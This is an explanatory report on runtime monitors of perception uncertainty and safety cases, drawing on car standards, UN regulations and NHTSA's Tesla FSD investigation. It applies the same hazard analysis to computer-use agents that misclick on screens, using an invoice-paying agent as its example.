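# Runtime monitoring of perception uncertainty in safety cases for AI agents

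## What a perception monitor is and how a safety case uses it

A perception monitor checks, while a system is running, whether the system's reading of its visual input is reliable enough to act on. If the check fails, the monitor raises an alarm and the system switches to a safer action. For example, a car slows down, or a program checks the screen again or asks a person. Most research on these monitors is about machines that move, such as self-driving cars and drones. AI agents, which are programs that use large models to carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, face the same problem whenever they act on an image from a camera or a computer screen.

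On 28 November 2023, a Tesla Model Y running the company's Full Self-Driving software struck and killed Johna Story, aged 71, on an Arizona highway. Story had got out of a car to help direct traffic after an earlier crash in sun glare. The US road-safety regulator is investigating the software. *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports the regulator's finding that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common road conditions that impaired the cameras' view and did not leave drivers enough time to react.

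A computer-use agent, which operates a desktop by taking screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes, had a milder version of this problem on a travel website. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, describes an agent that had to select a suite at a Paris hotel while a pop-up advertisement drifted across the page. The agent took a screenshot, located the Close button and clicked there, but the pop-up had already moved, and the next attempts failed the same way. The paper also records Claude Opus 4.7 getting past the pop-up, but the delay between observation and action is a general problem. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average delay of 6.51 seconds on the original OSWorld benchmark. The missed clicks on the pop-up only wasted time, but the same error next to a payment button could lose money. *SafeGround*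 (2026), a study of uncertainty in agents' clicks, gives erroneous financial transactions as its example of an irreversible error.

### From hazard to fallback

A hazard is a state or behaviour of the whole system that could lead to harm, such as a car holding its speed towards an undetected pedestrian or an agent about to pay an invoice into the wrong account. *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, a paper from the car industry by Aravantinos and Schlicht, argues that only the complete vehicle is safe or unsafe, so nobody can make a neural network safe by itself. Many perception errors are harmless. For example, a car whose software mistakes a tree for a street lamp may drive exactly as it would have otherwise.

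*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety monitor as a component that checks whether the system is violating a safety property and triggers a corrective action if it is. Older monitors check the system's decisions and assume that it perceives its surroundings correctly. On a factory robot, for instance, a simple rule can compare the braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. No such rule works on raw camera pixels, because pixel values do not directly indicate whether a pedestrian is there. A perception monitor therefore has to check the perception step itself.

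The full chain runs from input through perception, monitor and alarm to fallback. NightWatch, the system that Su and colleagues built for computer-use agents, has every link:

- The input is the stream of frames on the screen.
- Perception happens in the agent's main model, which takes one screenshot, reasons about it and proposes a click.
- The monitor is a second, much smaller model. It compares the agent's last screenshot with the current screen and outputs probabilities for a fixed set of questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the target of the click is still present and uncovered.
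- The alarm is a plain rule that fires when the highest of the relevant probabilities reaches a threshold.
- The fallback discards the click before it reaches the screen, takes a new screenshot and starts the step again.

A failure at any step undermines the rest, and the last step, responding to the alarm, gets the least attention. Ferreira and colleagues observe that most studies of monitors don't examine what happens after the alarm. The usual responses in a car can themselves be dangerous, because an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway and a driver who is suddenly given control may not have time to use it.

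The monitor keeps some of the perception model's errors from having consequences, but it does not make the model err less often. Car engineers usually reserve this approach for hardware. Because hardware fails at random, they can measure how often it fails and add a mechanism to detect the failures. Ordinary software fails the same way every time, so they are expected to find the bug and fix it. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that neural networks, although they are software, fail more like hardware. For example, shifting a pedestrian slightly within the image may change the network's result. Engineers cannot list such failures in advance, which is a good reason to look for them at run time.

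### The safety case

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, a definition taken from the car industry's main standard. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning* (Burton, 2023) lists its parts as one or more claims, the evidence and assumptions that support them, and the arguments that connect the two.

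For an agent that pays invoices, the top claim might be that it pays a wrong account less than once in 100,000 invoices when it works in one named accounting program. The argument divides this into smaller claims: the agent seldom misreads an invoice, the monitor usually raises an alarm when it does, and after an alarm the payment reliably stops and a clerk takes over. Test results support each claim, and one assumption is that the invoices and screens in daily use resemble those in the tests.

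In Burton's formal statement of the problem, an engineer would like to show that a model *M* meets its guarantees *G* for every input *i*, under assumptions *A*. Nobody can test every input, so the engineer instead estimates the probability of success over the inputs that occur in the operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which the system is meant to work. The estimate comes from measuring properties such as error rates on a finite sample. The sample may not represent the domain, and the measured property may not represent the guarantee. Both limitations apply to a monitor's test results when they are used in the safety case. Some risk remains in any case because, as Nolte and colleagues point out, developers cannot foresee every situation that an open environment will produce. The safety case has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

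### Poor input, misreading and unfamiliar scenes

Perception can fail because the input is poor, meaning it lacks information the system needs. Glare, fog and faulty sensors cause this in cameras, and shrinking a screenshot until the small text blurs causes it in computer-use agents. The drifting pop-up is a less obvious example. Each screenshot was sharp and the agent may have read it correctly, but the page layout had changed by the time the agent clicked. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical user interfaces (GUIs), traces 26.3% of failures to tools that gave the agent screen evidence that was nonexistent, out of date or not tied to the live target.

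A system can also misread a good picture. *AgentSynth* (2025), which generates computer tasks for testing agents, reports that agents often identified the right element, such as the Save button, but then clicked on an advertisement or another icon instead. They often repeated the wrong click several times.

The remaining possibility is that the scene is unlike anything in training. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a network trained on street images that have no category for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the network cannot label it correctly. An overturned truck is a slightly different problem, because the network has a category for trucks but learned it from upright ones.

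These problems need different remedies. A check on image quality can catch fog or water drops on the lens, but not a model's misreading of a clear screenshot. A backup sensor or a noise filter may help when an image is foggy, but neither helps a model recognise the overturned truck. Models can also handle unfamiliar scenes correctly and fail on ordinary ones, so Ferreira and colleagues advise against treating an unfamiliar scene as an error in itself. They would score a monitor by how many wrong predictions it catches, whether or not the input was unusual.

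Engineers also distinguish types of uncertainty by whether more training data would reduce them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. If it has seen few overturned trucks, for example, training on several thousand pictures of them would reduce its uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the situation, such as when glare washes out a pedestrian or a parked van hides a child, and more training can't restore the missing information. A different observation, such as a radar reading or a full-resolution screenshot, might supply it, so what counts as aleatoric depends on the equipment. The type of uncertainty affects which fallback is useful, because looking again can supply a missing detail, but a model that has never learned an object will probably get it wrong a second time. A model may also misread a clear picture while its outputs indicate no uncertainty,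 which is the hardest case for any monitor that relies on those outputs.

### Where the warning comes from

**Self-uncertainty** is a signal computed from the model's own outputs. A network that sorts images into classes computes a number *a*<sub>c</sub> for each class *c* and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, *v*<sub>c</sub> = exp(*a*<sub>c</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*a*<sub>k</sub>). The simplest measure of uncertainty is one minus the largest probability. Aravantinos and Schlicht explain that this measure tends to be too low because the training examples put all the probability on the correct class, which pushes the network towards extreme outputs. Another method is to run the model several times on the same input and measure how much the answers differ. *SafeGround* samples click positions and uses their spread as the warning. A developer can also prompt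 the model for a confidence estimate.

An **internal-signal monitor** is a detector, trained separately from the model, that reads the model's hidden states (the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer) or its attention (the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes). To build one, engineers typically record these values for actions they know to be right or wrong, then train a small classifier to distinguish the two. This requires access to the model's internals, which buyers of commercial models generally lack. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro through vendor interfaces that did not expose hidden states, attention or probabilities for the words the models produced.

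An **external monitor** judges the input or the proposed action with its own data, rules or model. Examples include a rule that rejects overexposed frames, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) used to check the outlines a camera model has drawn, and NightWatch's small screen-watching model.

Ensembles are a borderline case. An ensemble is a group of models that perform the same task, and disagreement among them is a sign of doubt. It counts as self-uncertainty because the members share their input and training data, so they are all exposed to the same glare in an image and all lack training on the same objects. Ferreira and colleagues instead call a mechanism internal only if the monitored model itself learns to signal its failures, so they count both ensembles and hidden-state detectors as external. That distinction is useful for a team dividing up development work.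 For a safety case, it matters more which failures the monitor shares with the model, and even an external monitor may share some. For example, a separately trained model that checks a click against the same stale screenshot the agent used will approve the click for the same reason the agent proposed it.

### Measuring a monitor

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 20 of them wrong, and a monitor scores each action's risk before the agent carries it out.

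| Monitor's stated risk | Actions | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| 15% | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 80 |

If the alarm fires only at a score of 60% or higher, it catches 12 of the 20 wrong actions. The miss rate, the share of wrong actions that get through, is 8/20, or 40%. Car engineers report the share caught instead, here 60%, and call it diagnostic coverage. The false alarm rate, the share of correct actions that the monitor flags, is 8/80, or 10%. Lowering the threshold to 15% reduces the miss rate to 2/20, or 10%, but raises the false alarm rate to 42/80, or 52.5%. The agent then proceeds uninterrupted on 40 actions instead of 80. Conformal prediction and other methods can set the threshold from held-out data, but none of them removes the trade-off between misses and false alarms.

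The miss rate and the false alarm rate don't show how common errors are. If 2 of every 100 actions were wrong instead of 20, a monitor with the same 40% miss rate and 10% false alarm rate would catch about one error and stop about ten correct actions. People handling those alarms may well start dismissing them.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the monitor's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong action gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The wrong action scores higher in 1,092 of them and ties in 376, so the AUROC is (1,092 + 188) / 1,600 = 0.80. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but a safety case needs the miss rate at the threshold in use,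 which can differ considerably between two monitors with equal AUROC.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The monitor in the table is perfectly calibrated. Of the 40 actions it scored at 5%, 2 were wrong, and the other rows match too. Calibration alone does not make a monitor useful. A monitor that assigned a 20% risk to every action would also be perfectly calibrated, since 20 of the 100 are wrong, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because its scores would not distinguish those 20 from the rest. Relabeling the original monitor's scores from 5, 15 and 60% to 90, 95 and 99% would ruin its calibration, since actions with a stated risk of 90% would be wrong only 5% of the time. But the order of the scores would not change, so the AUROC would still be 0.80 and an alarm could catch the same errors.

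The absurd labels are easier to fix than the constant 20%. An engineer can replace each score with how often that score went with an error in past tests, but relabelling can't make a constant score distinguish risky cases from safe ones. If the score only triggers an alarm, it just needs to rank cases correctly by risk. It must also be calibrated if someone wants to multiply the stated risk by the harm an error would cause, or quote it in a safety case.

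Kumar and colleagues treat ranking and calibration as separate objectives in their tests of click errors. They found that some hidden-state detectors had an average gap above 0.40 between stated and observed frequency, even after such a correction. None of these was the best-ranking detector of its kind on the same model and dataset, so in that experiment a developer could have avoided the worst calibration without giving up good ranking.

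## How cars detect degraded sensing and fall back

Miss rates and false alarm rates treat each action as a separate event, but driving also imposes a deadline. A program that is unsure about a button can usually wait, while a car at 60 km/h travels nearly 17 metres every second that its monitor spends checking whether the cameras are still working properly. Car engineers and regulators have therefore had to decide what a system should do when its sensing gets worse, and how soon.

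### Hazards without a broken part

Two international standards divide the hazards of a car's electronics according to whether something has broken. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a camera cable that works loose or a memory chip that corrupts a number. ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning hazards that arise even though every part works as intended. For example, when a low sun shines into a camera, the image may not show a pedestrian even if the lens, chip and software are all working correctly.

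Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily a driver could control it. The rating determines how strictly they must guard against the hazard. They usually do this with a mechanism that detects the underlying fault and puts the car into a safe state. Detection is fairly simple because the engineers know how a working part behaves. If a camera should deliver a frame every 33 milliseconds, a counter will show almost at once that the frames have stopped. The total time to detect the fault and react must fit within the fault tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time in which the fault could lead to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acted.

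A frame counter cannot detect glare, because the frames still arrive on time and in the right format, and only their content is poor. The point at which a poor image becomes a faulty one depends on where the car is driving. A view of 40 metres is ample in a car park but dangerously short on a fast motorway.

ISO 21448 attributes such a hazard to a performance insufficiency, which is a limit on the system's technical ability, combined with a triggering condition that turns this limit into hazardous behaviour. For example, a camera may be unable to record very bright and very dark areas in one image, so the car fails to brake when the sun is low over a wet road. The specification can also be insufficient, for example if the designers never considered horse-drawn carts and so did not require the car to recognise them.

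The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Low sun may be a known and harmless scenario on a dry road, where tests have shown that the camera copes, but a known and hazardous one on a wet road. The most troublesome scenarios are the hazardous ones that nobody has thought of, perhaps the sun's reflection in the polished back of a tanker. Engineers search for these by driving long distances, varying scenarios in simulation and studying what happens to cars already on the road. They can address the ones they find, but no amount of driving proves that none are left.

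For a known triggering condition, engineers can improve the sensor, restrict what the car does in that condition, or have the car hand control to the driver. Restriction and handover both need a runtime monitor to detect the condition. Engineers can build a detector for glare and test it on thousands of glare images, but for a condition nobody has identified, the car depends on more general warning signs, such as a disagreement between camera and radar. Neural networks add many such conditions because engineers cannot list the networks' failures in advance.

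### Dirty and blinded cameras

Dirt on a lens stays in the same place in the image while the road moves, so software can find it by comparing successive frames. Other checks measure sharpness, because water drops blur fine detail, or count the saturated pixels that strong glare produces. Engineers also train small neural networks on pictures taken through dirty lenses to label each patch of the image as clean, partly obscured or opaque. The car can then wash the lens, ignore the obscured part of the image or slow down.

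Fog is harder to detect than mud on the lens because it has no edge and covers the whole view. But it reduces contrast more at greater distances, so software can estimate visibility from how far ahead the lane markings still stand out. Before acting on a blockage score, the car also needs to account for where the blockage is, because mud over the sky matters much less than the same amount over the lane ahead.

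### What UN Regulation 157 requires of the sensors

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2022) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane and control its speed while the person in the driver's seat does something else. The original version allowed this only in passenger cars at up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. In practice, that mostly meant motorway traffic jams. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h, but the original rules show most simply how sensing, speed and fallback fit together.

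The detection range is the distance at which the sensing system can reliably recognise a target and generate a control signal, after allowing for wear over the vehicle's life. The manufacturer must declare a forward range of at least 46 metres. A test laboratory then checks that the car detects road users at the declared distance or farther. The sensors must also cover the full width of the neighbouring lanes.

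The regulation also requires the car to check continuously for failures and for its current detection range, because a range measured on a test track is weak evidence of the range on a wet evening two years later. It gives the example of a car that has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared range since starting. This is good evidence that the sensors could detect objects that far away at that moment, but it does not show that they still can after the car has entered a fog bank. A lack of distant detections on an empty road also does not show that the range has shrunk. A continuous check therefore needs other evidence, such as the visibility of lane markings or a comparison between sensors.

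The check determines how fast the car may go. The manufacturer declares a top speed for ideal conditions. On the road, the system sets its own "maximum operational speed" based on what its sensors can do in the current conditions, and this may be much lower. Traffic may then slow the car further.

Paragraph 7.1.3 requires the system to have strategies for detecting environmental conditions that reduce its detection range and for compensating for them. For example, it could block activation, return control to the driver and switch off, or slow down when visibility is too low. The paragraph sets no minimum visibility, no time limit for detecting the loss of range and no permitted miss rate. The manufacturer describes its strategies, and assessors judge them as part of a safety audit.

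Cases where the system misreads a good image get less attention. Paragraph 7.1.6 states that "a single perception malfunction without failure should not induce hazardous event". ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard. The paragraph uses "should" where the neighbouring paragraphs use "shall", but manufacturers must still describe how their design handles such errors and demonstrate that it is safe.

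### How visibility limits speed

A car must be able to stop within its detection range. At speed *v* it travels *vt* metres during a delay of *t* seconds before the brakes act, then *v*²/(2*a*) metres while braking at a steady deceleration *a*. The example here uses illustrative values of 0.5 seconds for the delay and 5 m/s² for the deceleration. Regulation 157 classes braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. From 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), the car needs 8.3 metres for the delay and 27.8 metres for the braking, about 36 metres in all. The required detection range of 46 metres leaves roughly 10 metres to spare.

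Now suppose that heavy spray cuts the view to *d* = 20 metres. Setting the stopping distance equal to the view and solving for speed gives

*v* = −*at* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) = −2.5 + √(6.25 + 200) ≈ 11.9 m/s,

or about 43 km/h. The same formula gives the highest safe speed for other views:

| View ahead | Highest speed at which the car can stop in time |
|---|---|
| 46 m | 69 km/h |
| 30 m | 54 km/h |
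| 20 m | 43 km/h |
| 10 m | 28 km/h |

If the car does not detect the spray and continues at 60 km/h, it will hit a stationary vehicle at about 46 km/h, even if it brakes as soon as the vehicle comes into view. If the monitor detects the spray but estimates the view at 30 metres when it is really 20, the car will slow to 54 km/h and still hit the vehicle at about 36 km/h. The monitor therefore has to detect poor visibility and estimate how poor it is. Slow processing also lowers the speed at which the car can stop in time. With a delay of 1.5 seconds instead of 0.5, that speed is only 31 km/h for a 20-metre view. The wet road may also lengthen the braking distance, which would require a still lower speed.

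HORIBA MIRA, a British vehicle engineering company, describes degraded modes for faults and bad weather in its *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023). In these modes, a car keeps driving but slows down, gives up certain manoeuvres or avoids parts of its route. Developers would record the permitted combinations of conditions, abilities and working equipment, for example in a matrix.

HORIBA MIRA also requires the operational design domain to include every foreseeable situation in which the car would have to act immediately. A developer therefore cannot avoid handling fog by declaring it outside the domain, because a car that runs into a fog bank still has to drive through the first few seconds of it.

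### Handing over and stopping

When the system can no longer continue, it issues a transition demand, the term in Regulation 157 for a request that the driver take over. It must do so as soon as it detects an unplanned event such as bad weather or missing lane markings. The warning combines a visual signal with a sound or a vibration and must escalate within 4 seconds.

If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill in its lane, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s². This standstill is the minimal risk condition. The car must not move off again without manual input, and the driver can't use the system again until the next engine start.

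The car can hand over control only if the driver is available, so it checks that the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened. It must also detect at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking or a head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't detect them, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it issues a transition demand.

The system must continue driving during the handover. At 60 km/h the car covers 167 metres in 10 seconds, and braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 35 metres, so it stops about 14 seconds and 200 metres after the demand. If it can see only 20 metres ahead, it must slow down at once, because otherwise it will travel most of that distance too fast to stop within the 20 metres it can see. The regulation allows it to slow down during the handover, but not to stop unless the situation requires it.

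The 10-second wait suits conditions that worsen gradually better than a sudden loss of vision. The system may skip the wait after a severe failure, but the failure of a single sensor counts as severe only when something else also affects safe operation. Glare leaves every component working, so it does not clearly count as one. The remaining protection is the emergency manoeuvre, in which the car brakes as hard as necessary to avoid an imminent collision, but this helps only if the sensors detect the obstacle.

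Regulation 157's original manoeuvre leaves the car standing in a traffic lane, where a following driver in the same fog may not see it. China's new national standard, GB 44721:2026, includes lane changes during the manoeuvre, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues vehicle regulations. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. A lane change could take the car to a safer place, but it relies more on sensors that may already be impaired.

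### UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26. Both cover systems that perform the whole driving task within a stated operational design domain, including systems that need no driver. They have largely the same technical requirements but different legal effects. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A GTR is a template that each country can choose to put into its own law.

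Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the participating countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a shorter wait of roughly one month.

The new rules contain far fewer fixed numbers than Regulation 157. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft GTR, reports that the draft imposes a general duty to detect and respond to relevant objects and events, but sets no quantitative performance requirements and mandates no particular technology. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to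 a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

A manufacturer therefore has to choose detection ranges and warning times and defend them in its safety case. The case must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk, judged against a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer describes the operational design domain, including weather and lighting, identifies the hazards, and supports its claims with simulation, track tests and road tests. This approach can accommodate very different sensor designs, but two manufacturers may defend quite different standards for the same glare, and the assessor has no common figure to judge them by.

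GlobalAutoRegs summarises draft guidance proposed in April 2026 that would let assessors run tests inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it. A visibility monitor has to work at that boundary. Another proposal, which explains what "sufficient" testing of the fallback means, encourages manufacturers to justify their choice and number of scenarios but no longer refers to statistical methods for deciding the sample size. A manufacturer could therefore present a fallback that worked in every chosen scenario without having run enough trials to establish a low failure rate.

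The fallback depends on whether the system expects a person to help. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT, describes both arrangements. If the design includes a "fallback user", the system must check that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, the new rules' term for a safe and controlled state. A system designed without a fallback user must always reach that state on its own.

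Some important details are still undecided. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that a vehicle should go straight to a mitigated risk condition when there is too little time for a handover. This would cover a camera suddenly blinded by glare. They also want the vehicle to end the handover and fall back if the user is not suitably engaged when the available time runs out. A British paper lists leaving the operational design domain among the reasons for a mitigated risk condition, alongside faults, collisions and failed handovers, and raises questions about how to define the condition. GlobalAutoRegs summarises all these papers.

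After approval, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities. Vehicles carry a data recorder for this purpose. Reportable occurrences include a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. However, in a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering society SAE points out that the text does not require a report when the vehicle reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, or when conflicts with other traffic occur on the way.

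A vehicle cannot log a loss of visibility that it did not detect, so manufacturers that rely on the vehicle's own alerts to find cases of degraded sensing will overlook many that the monitor missed. To find those cases, somebody has to examine recordings from crashes and near misses in which no alert occurred.

### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, falls outside Regulation 185 and GTR 26 because it is a driver assistance system. The driver has to watch the road at all times and may need to act at any moment, so there is no 10-second handover. UN rules on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, warn that the better such a system works, the more its driver is likely to trust it and the less closely they may supervise it. A driver who has stopped paying close attention depends heavily on the car's warnings.

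The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether those warnings work. It opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. The closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, including the fatal one in Arizona. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded this to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. At this stage NHTSA gathers evidence before deciding whether to seek a recall.

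According to NHTSA, the alleged defect is that FSD's monitor, the degradation detection system, fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately when visibility is reduced. Tesla introduced the system in mid-2021, when it began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. In the crashes under review, the system missed the loss of visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

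NHTSA found more crashes in similar conditions in material Tesla supplied. In each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The driving software and its monitor depend on the same cameras, so they may have failed together. Radar could have provided independent evidence of a vehicle ahead. NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

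Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the update could have affected those crashes without preventing them. The miss rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes either, because they exclude the times when the system warned a driver in time. The count may also be too low, since Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes uniformly. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it extended its concern to the updated system and added six more recent incidents for study.

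During an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also said that it has a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates degradation from glare. If this works as described, it would improve the image and leave the monitor with less to detect. It could not reveal a vehicle hidden behind thick dust, so the car would still need a monitor for other conditions.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, breaks the warning process into steps. For each condition in which the system disengages and hands control to the driver, NHTSA asks for the time:

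- from when the obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises reduced visibility that may degrade its sensing;
- from that recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or to disengage;
- from the initial detection until any alert to the driver;
- from the alert until the system disengages.

For each crash, it also asks for the time between the last visibility alert and the detection of the crash. Another request covers research on drivers' reaction times, which completes the link between the alert and the driver's response.

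A monitor's miss rate is meaningful for a moving car only if an alert that arrives too late counts as a miss. Suppose a car at 100 km/h drives into glare. If the system takes 2 seconds to recognise the problem and 1 second to alert the driver, and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to look up and brake, the car will travel about 153 metres before it begins to slow. Braking at 5 m/s² takes another 77 metres. If the system recognised the glare 1 second sooner, the car would stop 28 metres earlier. A table of hits and misses would count both alerts as successful detections, even if only the earlier one could prevent a crash.

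NHTSA also asks Tesla for the numbers of true and false positives and negatives from two classifiers, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and the threshold at which each triggers. It asks how many training and test examples show fog, glare or airborne dust, because a classifier could score well overall and still perform poorly in the conditions in which the cars crashed if the test set contained few images of them. NHTSA separately requests monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help relate the number of crashes to the distance driven.

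NHTSA also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking and slowing related to poor visibility, and whether those changes altered the rate of missed detections. Raising a threshold to reduce needless braking could also delay a necessary warning. Even a timely detection does little good if the driver does not notice the alert. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks for the reasons and any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond.

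Tesla must also describe any reduced visibility conditions that its system cannot recognise. The answer would show which triggering conditions, in ISO 21448's terms, the company knows about but cannot detect at run time. NHTSA also asks whether the company's public statements, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", match what the system can do. A driver who believes that claim has little reason to take over in fog if the system gives no alert.

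NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to answer. For every change related to the alleged defect, Tesla must also state whether it intends to file a safety recall and, if not, give its technical or legal grounds.

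## How visual input fails AI agents on screens and in robots

Car engineers analyse sun glare as a triggering condition under ISO 21448, and the same method suits agents that work on computer screens. The analysis might start with a pop-up over a form, then trace the misreading it causes, the resulting wrong action and the possible harm.

### An agent that handles invoices

Suppose a company has a desktop agent that enters incoming invoices into an accounting program. The agent copies the supplier, the amount and the bank account into a form. If a clerk has already approved the invoice, the agent clicks "Pay now". Otherwise it must click "Save draft", which is right beside "Pay now". If it clicks "Pay now" by mistake, it sends money that nobody has approved.

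On the scales that car engineers use to rate hazards, the severity of a wrong payment depends on its amount and on whether the bank can recall it. The situation arises all day. With 50 drafts a day, an agent that hits "Pay now" by mistake once in 1,000 clicks will make a wrong payment about every 20 working days. A person may not be watching, so prevention depends on whether the program asks for confirmation or holds payments for an hour before sending them. The company could remove the hazard without any monitor by withdrawing the agent's permission to pay, but this agent needs that permission for the approved invoices.

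The table applies the same analysis to other triggering conditions. The last three rows concern a robot arm at a workbench.

| Triggering condition | Misreading | Wrong action | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downscaled screenshot | Reads 1,850 as 1,350 | Enters the wrong amount | The company underpays a supplier |
| Tiny or adjacent targets | Places "Save draft" too far to the right | Clicks "Pay now" | An unapproved payment goes out |
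| Stale frame after the page changes | Takes the old page for the current one | Clicks where "Save draft" used to be | The click lands on "Pay now" |
| Page still loading | Takes the previous invoice's bank account for the new one | Saves it under the wrong supplier | A later payment goes to the wrong account |
| Overlay or pop-up | Takes a dialog's "OK" button for part of the form | Confirms a change it has not read | The program alters a payment date or a supplier's record |
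| Unfamiliar layout | Expects the buttons in their old order | Clicks "Pay now" | An unapproved payment goes out |
| Glare | Takes a reflection for the edge of a metal part | Closes the gripper beside the part | The arm knocks the part off the bench |
| Occlusion | Takes the space behind a box to be empty | Reaches into it | The arm hits someone's hand |
| Motion blur | Misjudges where a moving object is | Closes the gripper too late | The arm drops a glass |

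### Small and crowded buttons

Suppose the accounting program fills a screen 3,840 pixels wide, and its "Save draft" and "Pay now" buttons are each 120 pixels wide with a 16-pixel gap between them. An agent that aims at the centre of "Save draft" will hit "Pay now" if it errs by more than 76 pixels to the right. Many agents shrink the screenshot before the model sees it, which saves computation. At a third of the original width, lettering 24 pixels high shrinks to 8, and the margin for error shrinks to about 25 pixels, because the software triples any error when it converts the position back to the real screen.

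The way a model expresses positions can add to the error. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open computer-use models that express every position on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On this screen, one unit is nearly 4 pixels. That hardly matters for a 120-pixel button, but it is a large part of a 10-pixel checkbox.

GUI grounding is the task of turning an instruction and a screenshot into a click position, and the newest models do it well. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the right element in 93.17% of cases on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution professional software, according to *GroundAnything* (2026). In *CUA-Lite* (2026), the same model scored 93.9% and 92.5% on two grounding tests, compared with 85.3% and 89.2% for Claude Opus 5. Kumar and colleagues measured only 36.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro for the older GPT-5.4, although they may have run the test differently.

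An average score can hide large differences between types of target. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leads *PointerBench* (2026), a benchmark of fine-grained clicks, with 97.6 on spreadsheets but only 69.6 on text. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro scored 92.0 on spreadsheets and 32.0 on text. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 0.2, which probably understates how well it can locate targets. The benchmark did not convert the raw output of newly added Gemini models between coordinate systems, and a mismatch would send nearly every click to the wrong place. The same mistake in a company's own software would be just as damaging, but a few test clicks would expose it.

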